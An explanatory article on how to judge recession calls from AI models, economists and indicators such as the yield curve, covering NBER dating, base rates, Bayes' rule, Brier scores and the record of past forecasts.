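# AI forecasts of recessions: what track records and out-of-sample tests can show

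## What a recession call is and how AI systems make one

A recession is a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A recession call is a statement, with or without a probability, that a recession will begin within a stated period or has already begun. Economists have long made such calls from interest rates, employment figures and surveys. Calls now also come from three uses of AI: statistical models trained on past economic data, new indicators that economists write with the help of AI coding assistants, and language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that people ask for a forecast. The makers of these methods often report a match with every past recession. How strong that evidence is for a method depends on whether its makers used information about those recessions to build it.

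A recession call is testable because it states a period. In November 2026, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reported a warning from the consultancy Oxford Economics that the US economy, then booming, "increasingly looks like it's in the late stages of the cycle". That statement gives no deadline, so the passing of any date could not prove it wrong. "A recession will begin by November 2027" would be wrong if no recession had begun by then. A single outcome cannot disprove "There is a 30% chance that a recession will begin by November 2027", but anyone can score a long series of such statements against what happened.

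### How the United States dates its recessions

The dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. Its Business Cycle Dating Committee, formed in 1978, picks the turning points, which are the peak (the month an expansion ends) and the trough (the month a recession ends). By convention, the peak month belongs to the expansion, so a recession's first month is the one after the peak.

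The committee asks how deep a decline is, how widely it has spread and how long it lasts. As NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains, an extreme result on one criterion can partly make up for a weak one on another. In 2020 the economy contracted for only two months, but so sharply and widely that the committee called it a recession. Members consult monthly series on income, spending, sales and industrial production, and two measures of employment. In recent decades they have put the most weight on real personal income without government transfers and on payroll employment, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, but they follow no fixed formula. They also don't use the newspaper rule of two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), which the 2001 recession did not meet. An AI model trained on NBER dates is therefore learning to reproduce a committee's judgement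 rather than an exact rule.

The committee deliberately waits to announce a peak until it is confident that, even if activity turned up again at once, the upturn would count as a new expansion. Waiting also gives the statistical agencies time to revise their first figures. The public therefore learns of recessions late, but since 1978 the committee has not changed a date after announcing it.

| First month of recession | Last month | NBER announces the start | Delay from first month | Delay from peak month |
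|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | July 1980 | June 1980 | 4 months | 5 months |
| August 1981 | November 1982 | January 1982 | 5 months | 6 months |
| August 1990 | March 1991 | April 1991 | 8 months | 9 months |
| April 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 | 7 months | 8 months |
| January 2008 | June 2009 | December 2008 | 11 months | 12 months |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | June 2020 | 3 months | 4 months |

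Published averages differ slightly because some papers count from the peak. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2026) counts from the first month of recession and gets a mean of 6.3 months. *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026) gives about seven months for the start of a recession and about fifteen for its end.

These waits are long compared with recessions themselves, which have lasted 10.3 months on average since 1945, by NBER's chronology. The 1990 and 2020 recessions were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and the 2001 recession was in its last month. Anyone grading a call that "a recession has begun" may have to wait up to a year for the answer. A wrong call takes even longer to expose because the committee announces only turning points. A month without an announcement could mean that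 no recession has started or that the committee is not yet sure.

### Forecasting, detecting and nowcasting

Headlines mix three tasks that differ in what they claim and in how soon anyone can check them.

Forecasting a recession means saying that one lies ahead, but the exact target varies. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimate the chance that the economy will be in recession in *any* of the next $h$ months, for horizons of one to twelve months. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) instead predicts whether the economy will be in recession *at* month $t+h$, where $t$ is the current month and $h$ is 3, 6 or 12. If a recession starts three months from now and ends before month twelve, the correct twelve-month forecast is yes for the first target and no for the second. A forecast of "30% at twelve months" therefore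 means different things depending on the target. The first target also counts a recession that is already under way, so a model can score well on it without predicting the start of a recession.

Detecting a recession means saying that it has begun before the NBER announces it. The best-known tool is the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. Even a perfect detector gains only a few months, the time the NBER takes to announce a recession after it begins.

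Nowcasting means estimating a figure for the current or just-ended period before the official number comes out. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow, for example, gives a running estimate of growth in the present quarter. (Some economists also use "nowcasting" for detecting a recession.) A nowcast of shrinking GDP is not a recession call, since the NBER does not date recessions by GDP alone. But nowcasts are much easier to test, because the official release shows within weeks how accurate they were. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four language models with web search estimate sixteen US indicators every hour until each official release. In six months they could grade the models on dozens of releases, and they found overall accuracy broadly comparable to that of professional forecasters. A six-month test of recession forecasts would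 usually include no recession. Skill at nowcasting may well help with calling recessions, but it is a different skill, so a good nowcasting record does not show that a model can call recessions.

A single news story can contain two of these. In April 2026, *Top economist Mark Zandi says the indicator that has called every recession* (Angelo, 2026) reported that a new index from Zandi, the chief economist of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics, signalled a recession already under way. The same article gave the firm's probability of a recession in the next twelve months as 48.6%. The index was a detection and the probability was a forecast. They seem inconsistent, because someone who fully believed the index would have put the probability close to 100%.

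### The three kinds of AI call

The first and oldest kind is a trained model. It turns a month's indicators into a probability of recession, using the relation between indicators and recessions that best fits past data. Economists have long done this with logistic regression, which adds up the indicators with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability. Machine-learning methods put fewer restrictions on the shape of the relation. A common choice is the random forest, which OECD researchers (2025) have tried on recession risk in member countries.

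A random forest consists of decision trees, and a decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the month's data. The first question might be whether the interest rate on ten-year government bonds is below the rate on two-year bonds. If it is, the next might be whether building permits have fallen by more than a tenth. Each chain ends in a group of past months with the same answers. The computer builds the tree by picking the questions that best separate the months that came before a recession from the months that did not. A new month is then matched to a group by its answers, and the tree's vote is whatever happened after most of the past months in that group.

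A single tree tends to fit accidents of the data, so the forest contains hundreds of trees. The computer grows each one from a different random draw of past months and considers only a random handful of indicators for each question, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest's probability of recession is the share of trees that vote for it. *Recession Watch* (DeAntonio, Hopkins and Whitcher, 2025) illustrates this for Moody's model with three trees, of which two vote "no recession" and one votes "recession", giving a probability of 33%. *Winter is coming* (Ma, 2025) reports the same kind of number, a reading of 49% from Moody's machine-learning indicator.

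Other forests average the shares from each tree's group instead of counting votes. Suppose that a recession followed 10% of the past months in the first tree's group, 30% in the second's and 80% in the third's. Counting votes gives one in three, or 33%, while averaging gives 40%, so the choice of method alone changes the answer by seven points. Neither figure can be relied on as a probability until someone has checked the forest's ratings against outcomes, for example by testing whether recessions followed about 40% of the months that it rated at 40%.

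With the second kind of call, the AI helps to write the formula and is not used after that. Zandi's index is the prominent example. According to Axios' *A new recession red flag* (2026), he came up with it over a weekend while "playing around with Claude Code", Anthropic's coding assistant, and it amounts to a Sahm rule adjusted for people who leave the labour force. Anyone can compute such a formula in a spreadsheet and judge whether its logic makes sense. But readers can't tell from the finished formula how many others its maker tried first, and with a coding assistant each further attempt takes little effort.

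The third kind is a language model that someone asks for a number. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) lists what an economic forecasting prompt usually contains: today's date, the date to forecast, a date after which the model should use no information, the variable in question and some facts about the economy. In one example, the prompt told the model, Kimi-K2, that it was May 2005, gave it current growth, inflation and interest rates, and told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. It then asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead. Kimi-K2 wrote four paragraphs of reasoning and answered 5.0%. The Fed's target in mid-May 2006 was 5%. The answer alone doesn't show whether the match came from reasoning or memory, because the model's training data ran far past 2006.

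Prompts also differ in how much information they give the model. The one in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives the event and its possible outcomes, and the model must rely on what it learned in training. The template in *LEAF* (2026) adds a list of evidence, including market prices, and asks for a probability from 0% to 100%. Professional economists now ask AI systems for probabilities too. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Deutsche Bank's US team put a structured probability question about inflation to three AI systems. Because the output is partly random, the same prompt can return different numbers on different tries, so a careful user asks many times and reports the spread.

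A language model's call may also draw on the other kinds. Around the end of March 2026, the AI company Opper put two questions to six language models. All six voted no on *Is the US currently in a recession?*, and four voted yes on *Is the U.S. headed for a recession in the next 12 months?* The results are compatible, since the first question is about detection and the second is about a forecast. But one of the yes votes relied on Moody's 49%, though it also cited lower odds from Goldman Sachs (25%) and the betting site Polymarket (35%). To that extent the vote repeated the random forest's call, and a reader who counted both would be counting the same evidence twice. The yes-or-no format also turned a probability just under one half into a "yes".

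### Three sorts of record

People who say that a method "has called every recession" can mean three things, which an invented example can help distinguish. Suppose that in December 2026 an economist wants a rule of the form "a recession has begun when the unemployment rate has risen $x$ percentage points from its low of the past year". She tries every value of $x$ from 0.1 to 1.5 on the data since 1948 and finds that 0.6 gives the fewest errors.

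*In-sample fit* is how closely her rule matches those same data. She picked 0.6 because it matched them, so the fit was bound to look good.

For a *backtest*, she pretends it is the end of 1989. She chooses $x$ from the data up to then, perhaps getting 0.5, and applies that rule to the four recessions that followed. This is a harder test because she didn't use those recessions to choose $x$. They may still have influenced her other choices, since she knew about 2008 when she decided to look at unemployment. Backtests also vary in strictness, for instance in whether they use the figures as first published or as later revised.

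For a *live forecast*, she publishes the rule now and posts its reading every month, before anyone knows the outcome, so nothing about the next recession can leak into the forecast.

Michaillat's paper on detecting recessions from unemployment and job vacancies includes a fit to data from 1929 to 2025, a simulated run that starts in January 1978, and a published reading of 0% for August 2026. Michaillat acknowledges that the simulated run is out of sample only in a limited sense, because he had seen the full history before starting work.

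What happened during the test period matters as much as the kind of test. In *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026), a model fitted to data from 1947–2021 gives a recession probability of essentially zero throughout 2022–2025. The NBER has dated no recession in those years, so the model raised no false alarms, meaning calls that no recession follows. But those years can't show whether it would detect a recession, and a model that always output "no recession" would have done equally well.

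### No record, no evidence?

A sceptic can take a strict or a moderate view of a recession call from an AI method with no record on recessions outside the data used to build it. The strict view is that the call is no evidence at all, and the moderate view is that it is a little evidence, much less than the method's makers suggest. Suppose someone puts the chance of a recession in the coming year at 15%, and then a new AI indicator of this kind signals one. The estimate should stay at 15% on the strict view and might rise to 18% or 20% on the moderate view, but a jump to 80% would be a mistake on either.

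The strict form is easy to apply, but it seems too strong because it treats a track record as the only reason to believe a method. A formula that tracks rising unemployment also draws on economists' knowledge that unemployment climbs quickly when recessions start. Sahm took roughly the moderate position when she spoke to Axios. She said that she understood the logic of Zandi's index and that it addressed a real weakness in her own rule, but that she did not think the country was in a recession.

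A different objection applies to both forms. Six US recessions have begun since the start of 1980, about one every eight years, and the NBER has dated none since 2020. If a method must call three new recessions before anyone takes it seriously, one launched in 2026 will probably wait until about 2050. By then its makers may have retired, and today's language models will certainly be out of use. A standard that takes decades to meet cannot be used to tell good new methods from bad ones. The sceptic can reply that this is unavoidable, and that a shortage of recessions does not make an untested method more accurate. But that reply defends the strict demand for new recessions only if nothing short of a recession can test a recession call. This is doubtful, because every month without a recession tests whether a method gives false alarms.

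## Base rates and the arithmetic of judging rare forecasts

How much a recession warning should change an estimate of recession risk depends first on the base rate, which is how often recessions occur. NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists every US peak and trough since 1854, so readers can calculate the US base rate from it.

### How often recessions begin

The list contains 34 recessions. Fifteen began in 1929 or later, and twelve in 1948 or later. Those twelve all began in different calendar years, so a recession began in 15.4% of the 78 years from 1948 to 2025. That is one recession every six and a half years, and 15% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that one begins in a given year. The estimate would be different for other periods or other questions.

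| What to count | Period | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in which a recession began | 1855–1919 | 16 of 65 | 25% |
| Years in which a recession began | 1929–2025 | 15 of 97 | 15% |
| Years in which a recession began | 1948–2025 | 12 of 78 | 15% |
| Years in which a recession began | 1983–2025 | 4 of 43 | 9% |
| Years with at least one month of recession | 1948–2025 | 21 of 78 | 27% |
| Months in recession | 1948–2025 | 124 of 936 | 13% |

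The 9% depends heavily on its start date, which falls just after two recessions in quick succession, and it is based on only four recessions. Even the 15% is imprecise. If the true rate has been constant since 1948, twelve recessions in 78 years give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 25%. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) concludes more generally that the recent history of one country contains too few recessions for reliable statistics.

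The gap between 15% and 27% comes from the difference between a recession that begins and one that is under way. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues forecast whether the economy will be in recession at any point in the next twelve months, and the base rate for that over rolling twelve-month periods is also about 27%. A model that forecasts a 27% chance therefore adds nothing to the historical average, whereas a 27% chance of a recession beginning in the next twelve months would be nearly double the base rate. The base rate is lower for shorter periods, and a recession has begun in only about 4% of quarters.

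Loungani and Trehan cite research on the postwar United States that found expansions do not become more likely to end as they age. That research gives no support for raising the estimated chance of a recession just because an expansion has lasted a long time.

A base rate also helps in reading surveys. At the end of November 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), the most common answer among macroeconomists asked when the next US recession would start was 2029 or later. This answer need not reflect optimism about the next two years, because an economist who knew only the base rate would have picked it too. With a 15% chance each year, the next recession starts in 2027 with probability 15%, in 2028 with probability 13%, and in 2029 or later with probability 72%.

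### From a warning to a probability

Suppose an indicator gives a warning in 80% of the years in which a recession begins (its recall) and in 10% of the years in which none does (its false-alarm rate). If recessions begin in 15% of years (the base rate), a warning means about a 59% chance of recession, not the 80% or 90% that many people would assume. Over 1,000 years, a recession would begin in 150, and the indicator would warn in 120 of those. It would also warn in 85 of the other 850 years, so a recession would follow 120 of its 205 warnings.

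Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula. With $R$ for "a recession begins" and $W$ for "the indicator warns",

$$P(R \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(W \mid R)\,P(R) + P(W \mid \text{no } R)\,P(\text{no } R)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.15}{0.80 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.85} \approx 0.59.$$

If the false-alarm rate is 25% instead of 10% and recall stays the same, the probability of a recession after a warning drops to 36%. Years without a recession are so much more common that false warnings outnumber correct ones. Even at the 10% rate in the first example, 41% of warnings are false, because the false-alarm rate is a share of the years without a recession, not of the warnings.

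The likelihood ratio expresses how strong a signal is whatever the base rate. For a warning, it is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, so it equals 8 in the first example and 3.2 in the second. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication of odds:

$$\text{odds after the warning} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Multiplying odds of 15 to 85 by 8 gives 120 to 85, which is a probability of 59% again. Someone who prefers the 9% base rate can use the same ratio and get 44%.

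Running the multiplication backwards gives the likelihood ratio an indicator needs to justify a given change in probability. Moving an estimate from 15% to 80% requires a ratio of about 23. An indicator with 90% recall would reach that only if its false-alarm rate were about 4%, which means false alarms in fewer than three of the 66 years since 1948 in which no recession began. The moderate sceptic's move from 15% to 18% or 20% corresponds to a ratio between 1.2 and 1.4.

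Data on the yield spread show how the quantities trade off. The spread is the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills, and a small or negative spread is a traditional warning sign of a recession. For each day from January 1962 to November 2021, Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, checked whether the spread was at or below a threshold and whether a recession began within twelve months. The likelihood ratios and the last column below are calculated from their counts.

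| Warn when the spread is at or below | Recall | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision | Days classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | 50% | 4% | 11.3 | 63% | 89.5% |
| 0.50 points | 80% | 14% | 5.5 | 46% | 84.8% |
| 0.91 points | 92% | 25% | 3.7 | 36% | 77.3% |
| Never warn | 0% | 0% | – | – | 86.7% |

A looser threshold catches more recessions but makes each warning less reliable. The 0.91 rule flagged 92% of the days before recessions, but nearly two in three of its warnings were false. Someone advertising the rule could truthfully report only the first figure, but a user needs both recall and precision. These figures also somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy, because Lahiri and Yang found the 0.91 threshold by searching the same data and because the data stop before the spread's false alarm after 2022.

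### Why accuracy misleads

When events are rare, a forecaster can score well on accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, without ever predicting one. A person who said "no recession will begin this year" every January from 1948 to 2025 would have been right in 66 years out of 78, or 85% of the time, and would have missed every recession. In the table above, never warning is more accurate than using either of the looser thresholds. Loungani and Trehan mention the safety of forecasting continued expansion as one of the possible reasons economists so seldom predict recessions.

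An economist who warns of a recession every year will, given enough time, almost certainly be able to point to one that came after a warning. If the chance of a recession is 15% a year, the probability that at least one begins is 56% within five years, 80% within ten and 96% within twenty. The economist's recall is perfect, but the false-alarm rate is also 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the warnings should not change anyone's estimate of recession risk.

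For forecasts that state a probability, a common measure is the Brier score. If $p_t$ is the probability stated for period $t$ and $y_t$ is 1 when a recession begins and 0 when none does, the score over $n$ forecasts is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t - y_t)^2,$$

and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for rain forecasts. His version added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern range for events with two outcomes.

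Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. Suppose someone states the same probability $p$ every year while recessions begin in a share $b$ of years. The average score is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = b$. Without any skill, then, the best course is to state the base rate. At $b = 0.15$ this scores 0.1275, against 0.15 for stating 0% every year and 0.85 for the pessimist who always states 100%.

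A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. University at Albany's *Econ Professor Wins Prize for Paper Forecasting Recession* (2022) reported an 80% likelihood that the United States would enter a recession in early 2023, based on a paper by Lahiri and Yang. No recession began, so the forecast scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$, while a forecast of 15% would have scored 0.02. If a recession had begun, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.72. Even perfectly calibrated 80% forecasts fail one time in five, and Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) lists chance as a possible explanation for the yield spread's failure in those years.

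A long series of scores is more informative, but only when compared with a benchmark. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lahiri and Wang (2006) scored the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey, on its average probabilities that GDP would fall in a given quarter, using data from 1968 to 2004. GDP fell in 14% of the quarters, so a constant forecast of 14% would have had a Brier score of 0.12, where 0 is perfect. The survey scored 0.077 for the current quarter, 36% better than that benchmark, and 0.127 for four quarters ahead, about 5% worse. The average probability given four quarters ahead was 18% both for quarters in which GDP fell and for quarters in which it did not.

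Those long-range forecasts also passed a test of calibration, which checks whether events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. But someone who always states the base rate is also well calibrated. To be useful, a forecaster must also give higher probabilities before recessions than at other times.

### Eight warnings out of eight

Suppose that a rule has given eight warnings and a recession followed each one. Its precision on record is 100%, but a less reliable rule could have had a lucky run. If a recession truly follows a share $p$ of its warnings, and the warnings are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is $p^8$. This is 5% when

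$$p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69.$$

Eight correct warnings out of eight rule out a true precision below about 69%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An indicator whose warnings are wrong three times in ten would still produce a perfect run of eight about once in seventeen attempts. The record also rules out an indicator no better than chance, since random warnings would be right only 15% of the time.

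Shorter runs are much weaker evidence. Three correct warnings out of three, the hypothetical entry requirement for a new method, rule out only a precision below 37%. Establishing a precision above 95% would require 59 correct warnings in a row, which would take more than 380 years at one recession every six and a half years.

All of this holds only if the maker fixed the rule before the eight recessions happened. If she fitted it to them, or kept the best of many rules, $p^8$ no longer gives the probability of the run, and the lower limit of 69% has no basis. That limit also applies only to precision, whereas "It has called all eight recessions" usually describes recall. In that case, the same arithmetic gives a lower limit of 69% for recall, and the rule could have raised any number of false alarms.

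### How long a skilled forecaster needs

A record of live forecasts accumulates slowly. A hypothetical forecaster publishes the probability of a recession each January. She states 50% in one year out of five and 6.25% in the other four, and recessions begin at those rates in each group of years. Her average forecast is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.0625 = 0.15$, which equals the base rate, so her skill lies entirely in telling risky years from safe ones. Her expected Brier score is 0.097, compared with 0.1275 for forecasting 15% every year.

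We can estimate how quickly a forecaster's record could convince a stranger of her skill by comparing her each year with a rival who always states a 15% chance of recession. The probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability the rival gave to it, is that year's likelihood ratio for her skill. Multiplying the yearly ratios gives the ratio for her whole record.

| Her forecast | What happens | How often | Ratio in her favour |
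|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Recession begins | 10% of years | 0.50 / 0.15 = 3.33 |
| 50% | None begins | 10% of years | 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.59 |
| 6.25% | Recession begins | 5% of years | 0.0625 / 0.15 = 0.42 |
| 6.25% | None begins | 75% of years | 0.9375 / 0.85 = 1.10 |

In three years out of four, nothing happens and her case improves by a tenth. It is easier to add than to multiply, so statisticians take logarithms. The natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome is the log score, and its unit is the nat. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest probabilities, but it punishes misplaced certainty without limit: a forecaster who states 0% and then sees a recession scores minus infinity. Her expected lead over the rival is

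$$0.10 \ln 3.33 + 0.10 \ln 0.59 + 0.05 \ln 0.42 + 0.75 \ln 1.10 \approx 0.097 \text{ nats a year}.$$

Suppose the stranger wants evidence of 20 to 1, enough to move someone who thought the odds were 20 to 1 against her skill to even odds. That is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, which at 0.097 nats a year takes $3.0 / 0.097$, or about 31 years, to accumulate.

The 31 years are an average, and the actual wait could vary a great deal with luck. After 31 years, there is still a roughly one in eight chance that the rival, who knows only the base rate, would be ahead of her. Greater skill shortens the wait, but even a forecaster with perfect foresight would need about seven years. Such a forecaster would state 100% before every recession and 0% in every other year, and would gain 0.42 nats a year on average.

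These figures support the objection that even a very good method would take too long to build a full record of live recession forecasts. They apply to one yes-or-no forecast a year about one country, and a method that can also be tested in other ways can be judged sooner.

### Why monthly forecasts are not separate tests

The forecaster can't shorten her 31 years to under three by publishing every month, because the forecasts would overlap. A forecast made at the end of December 2026 for the next twelve months covers January to December 2027. The one made a month later covers February 2027 to January 2028, so the two share eleven months. If a recession begins in December 2027, all twelve forecasts made from December 2026 to November 2027 cover its start, and a model that gave a high probability each time would score twelve hits from one recession.

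Shorter periods do not fully solve this. Forecasts for single months do not overlap, but the indicators they rely on change slowly, so a model that is wrong in March will probably be wrong in April for the same reason.

Statisticians allow for such repetition with an effective sample size, the number of independent forecasts that would pin down the average score equally well. If the correlation between one month's score and the next is $\rho$, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, then $n$ forecasts are worth about

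$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Ten years of monthly forecasts, 120 in all, carry about as much information as six independent ones if their serial correlation is $\rho = 0.9$. Papers that ignore this correlation report margins of error that are too narrow. *Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) provides corrected formulas and finds that the conventional ones understate how much a Brier score can vary by chance.

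Lahiri and Yang prefer daily yield-spread data partly because it supplies more observations. Their table covers 15,818 days, of which 2,104 fall in the twelve months before a recession, but it includes only eight recessions. The standard error on the 92% recall would be about 0.6 percentage points if every day were a separate test, but it is about 10 points if each recession counts once.

Michaillat faced the same limit with monthly data going back to 1929. His method signals a recession when an indicator crosses a threshold, but with fifteen recessions he could only place the true threshold within a range. He notes that narrowing the range would require more recessions.

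Recessions are so rare that a few new years of data can overturn conclusions drawn from decades. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, estimated a recession model from the yield spread and the short-term interest rate, and counted any probability above 33% as a warning. With data from 1960 to 2018, the model caught every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, which he set aside as untypical, but it gave a false alarm for 2024. He then re-estimated it with data up to August 2026, which added the pandemic and the false alarm. At the same threshold, the new version missed the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007–09 and still gave the false alarm for 2024.

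## The record of economists and of simple recession signals

A new method should outperform both the base rate and the economists and simple formulas that anyone can already consult at little or no cost. This is fairly easy a year ahead, because economists have foreseen very few recessions that early, but much harder when the task is to recognize that a recession has just begun.

### What 63 countries' forecasts show

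In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied forecasts of annual GDP growth for 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. The private forecasts came from Consensus Economics, which surveys economists every month in most countries. Surveys about a given year's growth start in January of the previous year, so they produce up to 24 successive average forecasts for that year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes its own forecasts each April and October.

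A recession was any year in which GDP fell, and a recession call was any average growth forecast below zero. Of the 1,306 country-years in the sample, 153 were recessions. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen by private economists (of 153) | Their false alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Precision | Recessions foreseen by the IMF (of 153) |
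|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 6 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 17 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 76% | 81 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 78% | 113 |

In April of the year before, private economists foresaw five of the 153 recessions. All five came in 2008 or later, and they foresaw none of the 70 earlier ones. Someone who forecast growth for every country in every year would have been right 88.3% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the economists. Even in October of the recession year, the economists were forecasting growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

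This way of counting is somewhat harsh because a growth forecast averages over the possible outcomes. An economist who sees a 30% chance of a 2% fall and a 70% chance of 3% growth should forecast 1.5% growth, and so gets no credit for seeing the risk of a recession. Even so, growth forecasts gave little early warning of recessions. In the April before a recession year, the average forecast was about 3% growth, close to the forecast for any other year. Forecasts for recession years began to fall below the rest only around the middle of the year before.

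The forecasts then fell too slowly. If forecasters used all their information at once, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one, because anything foreseeable would already be in the forecast. But An and colleagues found that when private forecasters cut a forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they tended to cut it by about another third of a point by the following October. In recession years, revisions were larger and An and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern, but the forecasts were still too high on average, by 4.8 points in the October before the recession year, 2.0 points in April and 0.4 points in October of the recession year.

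The IMF's forecasts were nearly the same as the private ones, and the correlation between the two sets of errors was above 0.9. Agreement between the IMF and private economists is therefore little more evidence than either forecast alone. Forty of the 153 recessions took place in 2009, during one worldwide slump, so testing a method on 63 countries provides far fewer independent tests than the number of recessions suggests.

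According to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting found that the IMF had predicted four of 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year before each one.

### The American survey

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has a better record at short range than four quarters ahead, where its probabilities scored no better than the base rate. Its average probability that GDP will fall in the next quarter is called the anxious index. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* point out that this is not the probability of a recession, since GDP can fall in one quarter without a recession.

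In *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, John Rekenthaler of the investment research firm Morningstar treated an average probability above 30% in the survey as a warning and ignored repeated high readings within the same episode. He counted ten warnings. Eight corresponded to recessions, covering every US recession since the survey began, and the other two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms.

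But most of the eight warnings came after the recession had started. In August 1990, the first month of a recession, the economists put the chance of a fall in GDP in the next quarter at 17.9%. They raised it to 41.5% in November, five months before the NBER announced the recession. The survey did better in 2001. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*, the index stood at 32% in February, and the recession's first month was April. Rekenthaler also tried a threshold of 20%, which gave earlier warnings of the recessions that began in 1980 and after the 2007 peak but added several false alarms.

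An AI method that detects recessions therefore has a strong competitor in this survey, and would only match it by catching all eight. For forecasts a year ahead, the yield spread is harder to beat. In *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, Coe and Vahey (2025) updated an older comparison with forecasts up to the end of 2023 and found that a model using only the spread still did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons. Their data include part of the period that most damaged the spread's reputation.

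### The recession that did not come

Until 2022, the yield curve had one of the best records of any recession signal. The curve inverts when long-term interest rates fall below short-term rates. Benzoni, Chyruk and Kelley (2018), in *Why does the yield-curve slope predict recessions?*, noted that the ten-year rate had fallen below the two-year rate before every US recession since the 1970s. Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, called inversion a robust indicator of postwar US recessions but said the evidence from other countries was less clear.

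In 2022 the yield curve inverted deeply and stayed inverted, and models estimated on pre-2020 data gave a high probability of recession in 2023–24, but no recession came. This took a long time to confirm because the signal has no fixed deadline. In March 2024, 22 of 34 bond strategists told Reuters that the curve had lost some of its predictive power. Chinn reported the poll on his blog, Econbrowser (2024), and pointed out that the inversion before the 2007–09 recession had begun a year and a half before the business-cycle peak. In December 2024, in *A Contrarian View on Recession Probabilities*, he still listed "the recession is yet to come" as a possible explanation, along with a changed economy, a wrong model and chance.

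The probabilities also depended on the period the data covered. Econbrowser's *The Recession Call Revisited* used the yield spread and the short-term interest rate to estimate the chance that the economy would be in recession in January 2025. The estimate was 79% with data from 1986 to October 2023 and 50% with data that stopped in 2018.

The Leading Economic Index of the Conference Board, a business research group, failed at about the same time. It combines ten series, including building permits, share prices, new claims for unemployment insurance and an interest-rate spread. According to the Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), the index signals a recession when it has fallen by more than 4.4% in six months and most of its components are weakening.

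In September 2022, The Conference Board (2022) described a sixth monthly fall in a row as "potentially signaling a recession". The six-month decline was 2.7%, which would not have met the 4.4% threshold, so the Board's economists were using judgement as well as a rule. *"Leading Economic Index" Predicts Recession for Early 2024* (Richter, 2023) collects their statements. In the report for November 2022, they expected a recession to start around the beginning of 2023. They later moved the start to mid-2023, then to the third quarter and then to the fourth. Each of these forecasts was testable and wrong, but a reader who saw only the latest report would have seen one forecast that had not yet been proved wrong.

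The Board withdrew the signal in February 2024, after the index had fallen for 23 months in a row (Reuters, 2024). It explained that six of the ten components had contributed positively over the previous six months. The index was at 102.7 then and at 99.5 in August 2026 (The Conference Board, 2026, for the later figure), although revisions make the two levels only roughly comparable. GDP nevertheless grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

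### A probability of 100%

On 17 October 2022, Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial data company, used a statistical model with 13 economic and financial indicators to put the probability of a US recession within twelve months at 100%. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the model's previous update had given 65%, and that 42 economists in a separate Bloomberg survey gave 60% on average.

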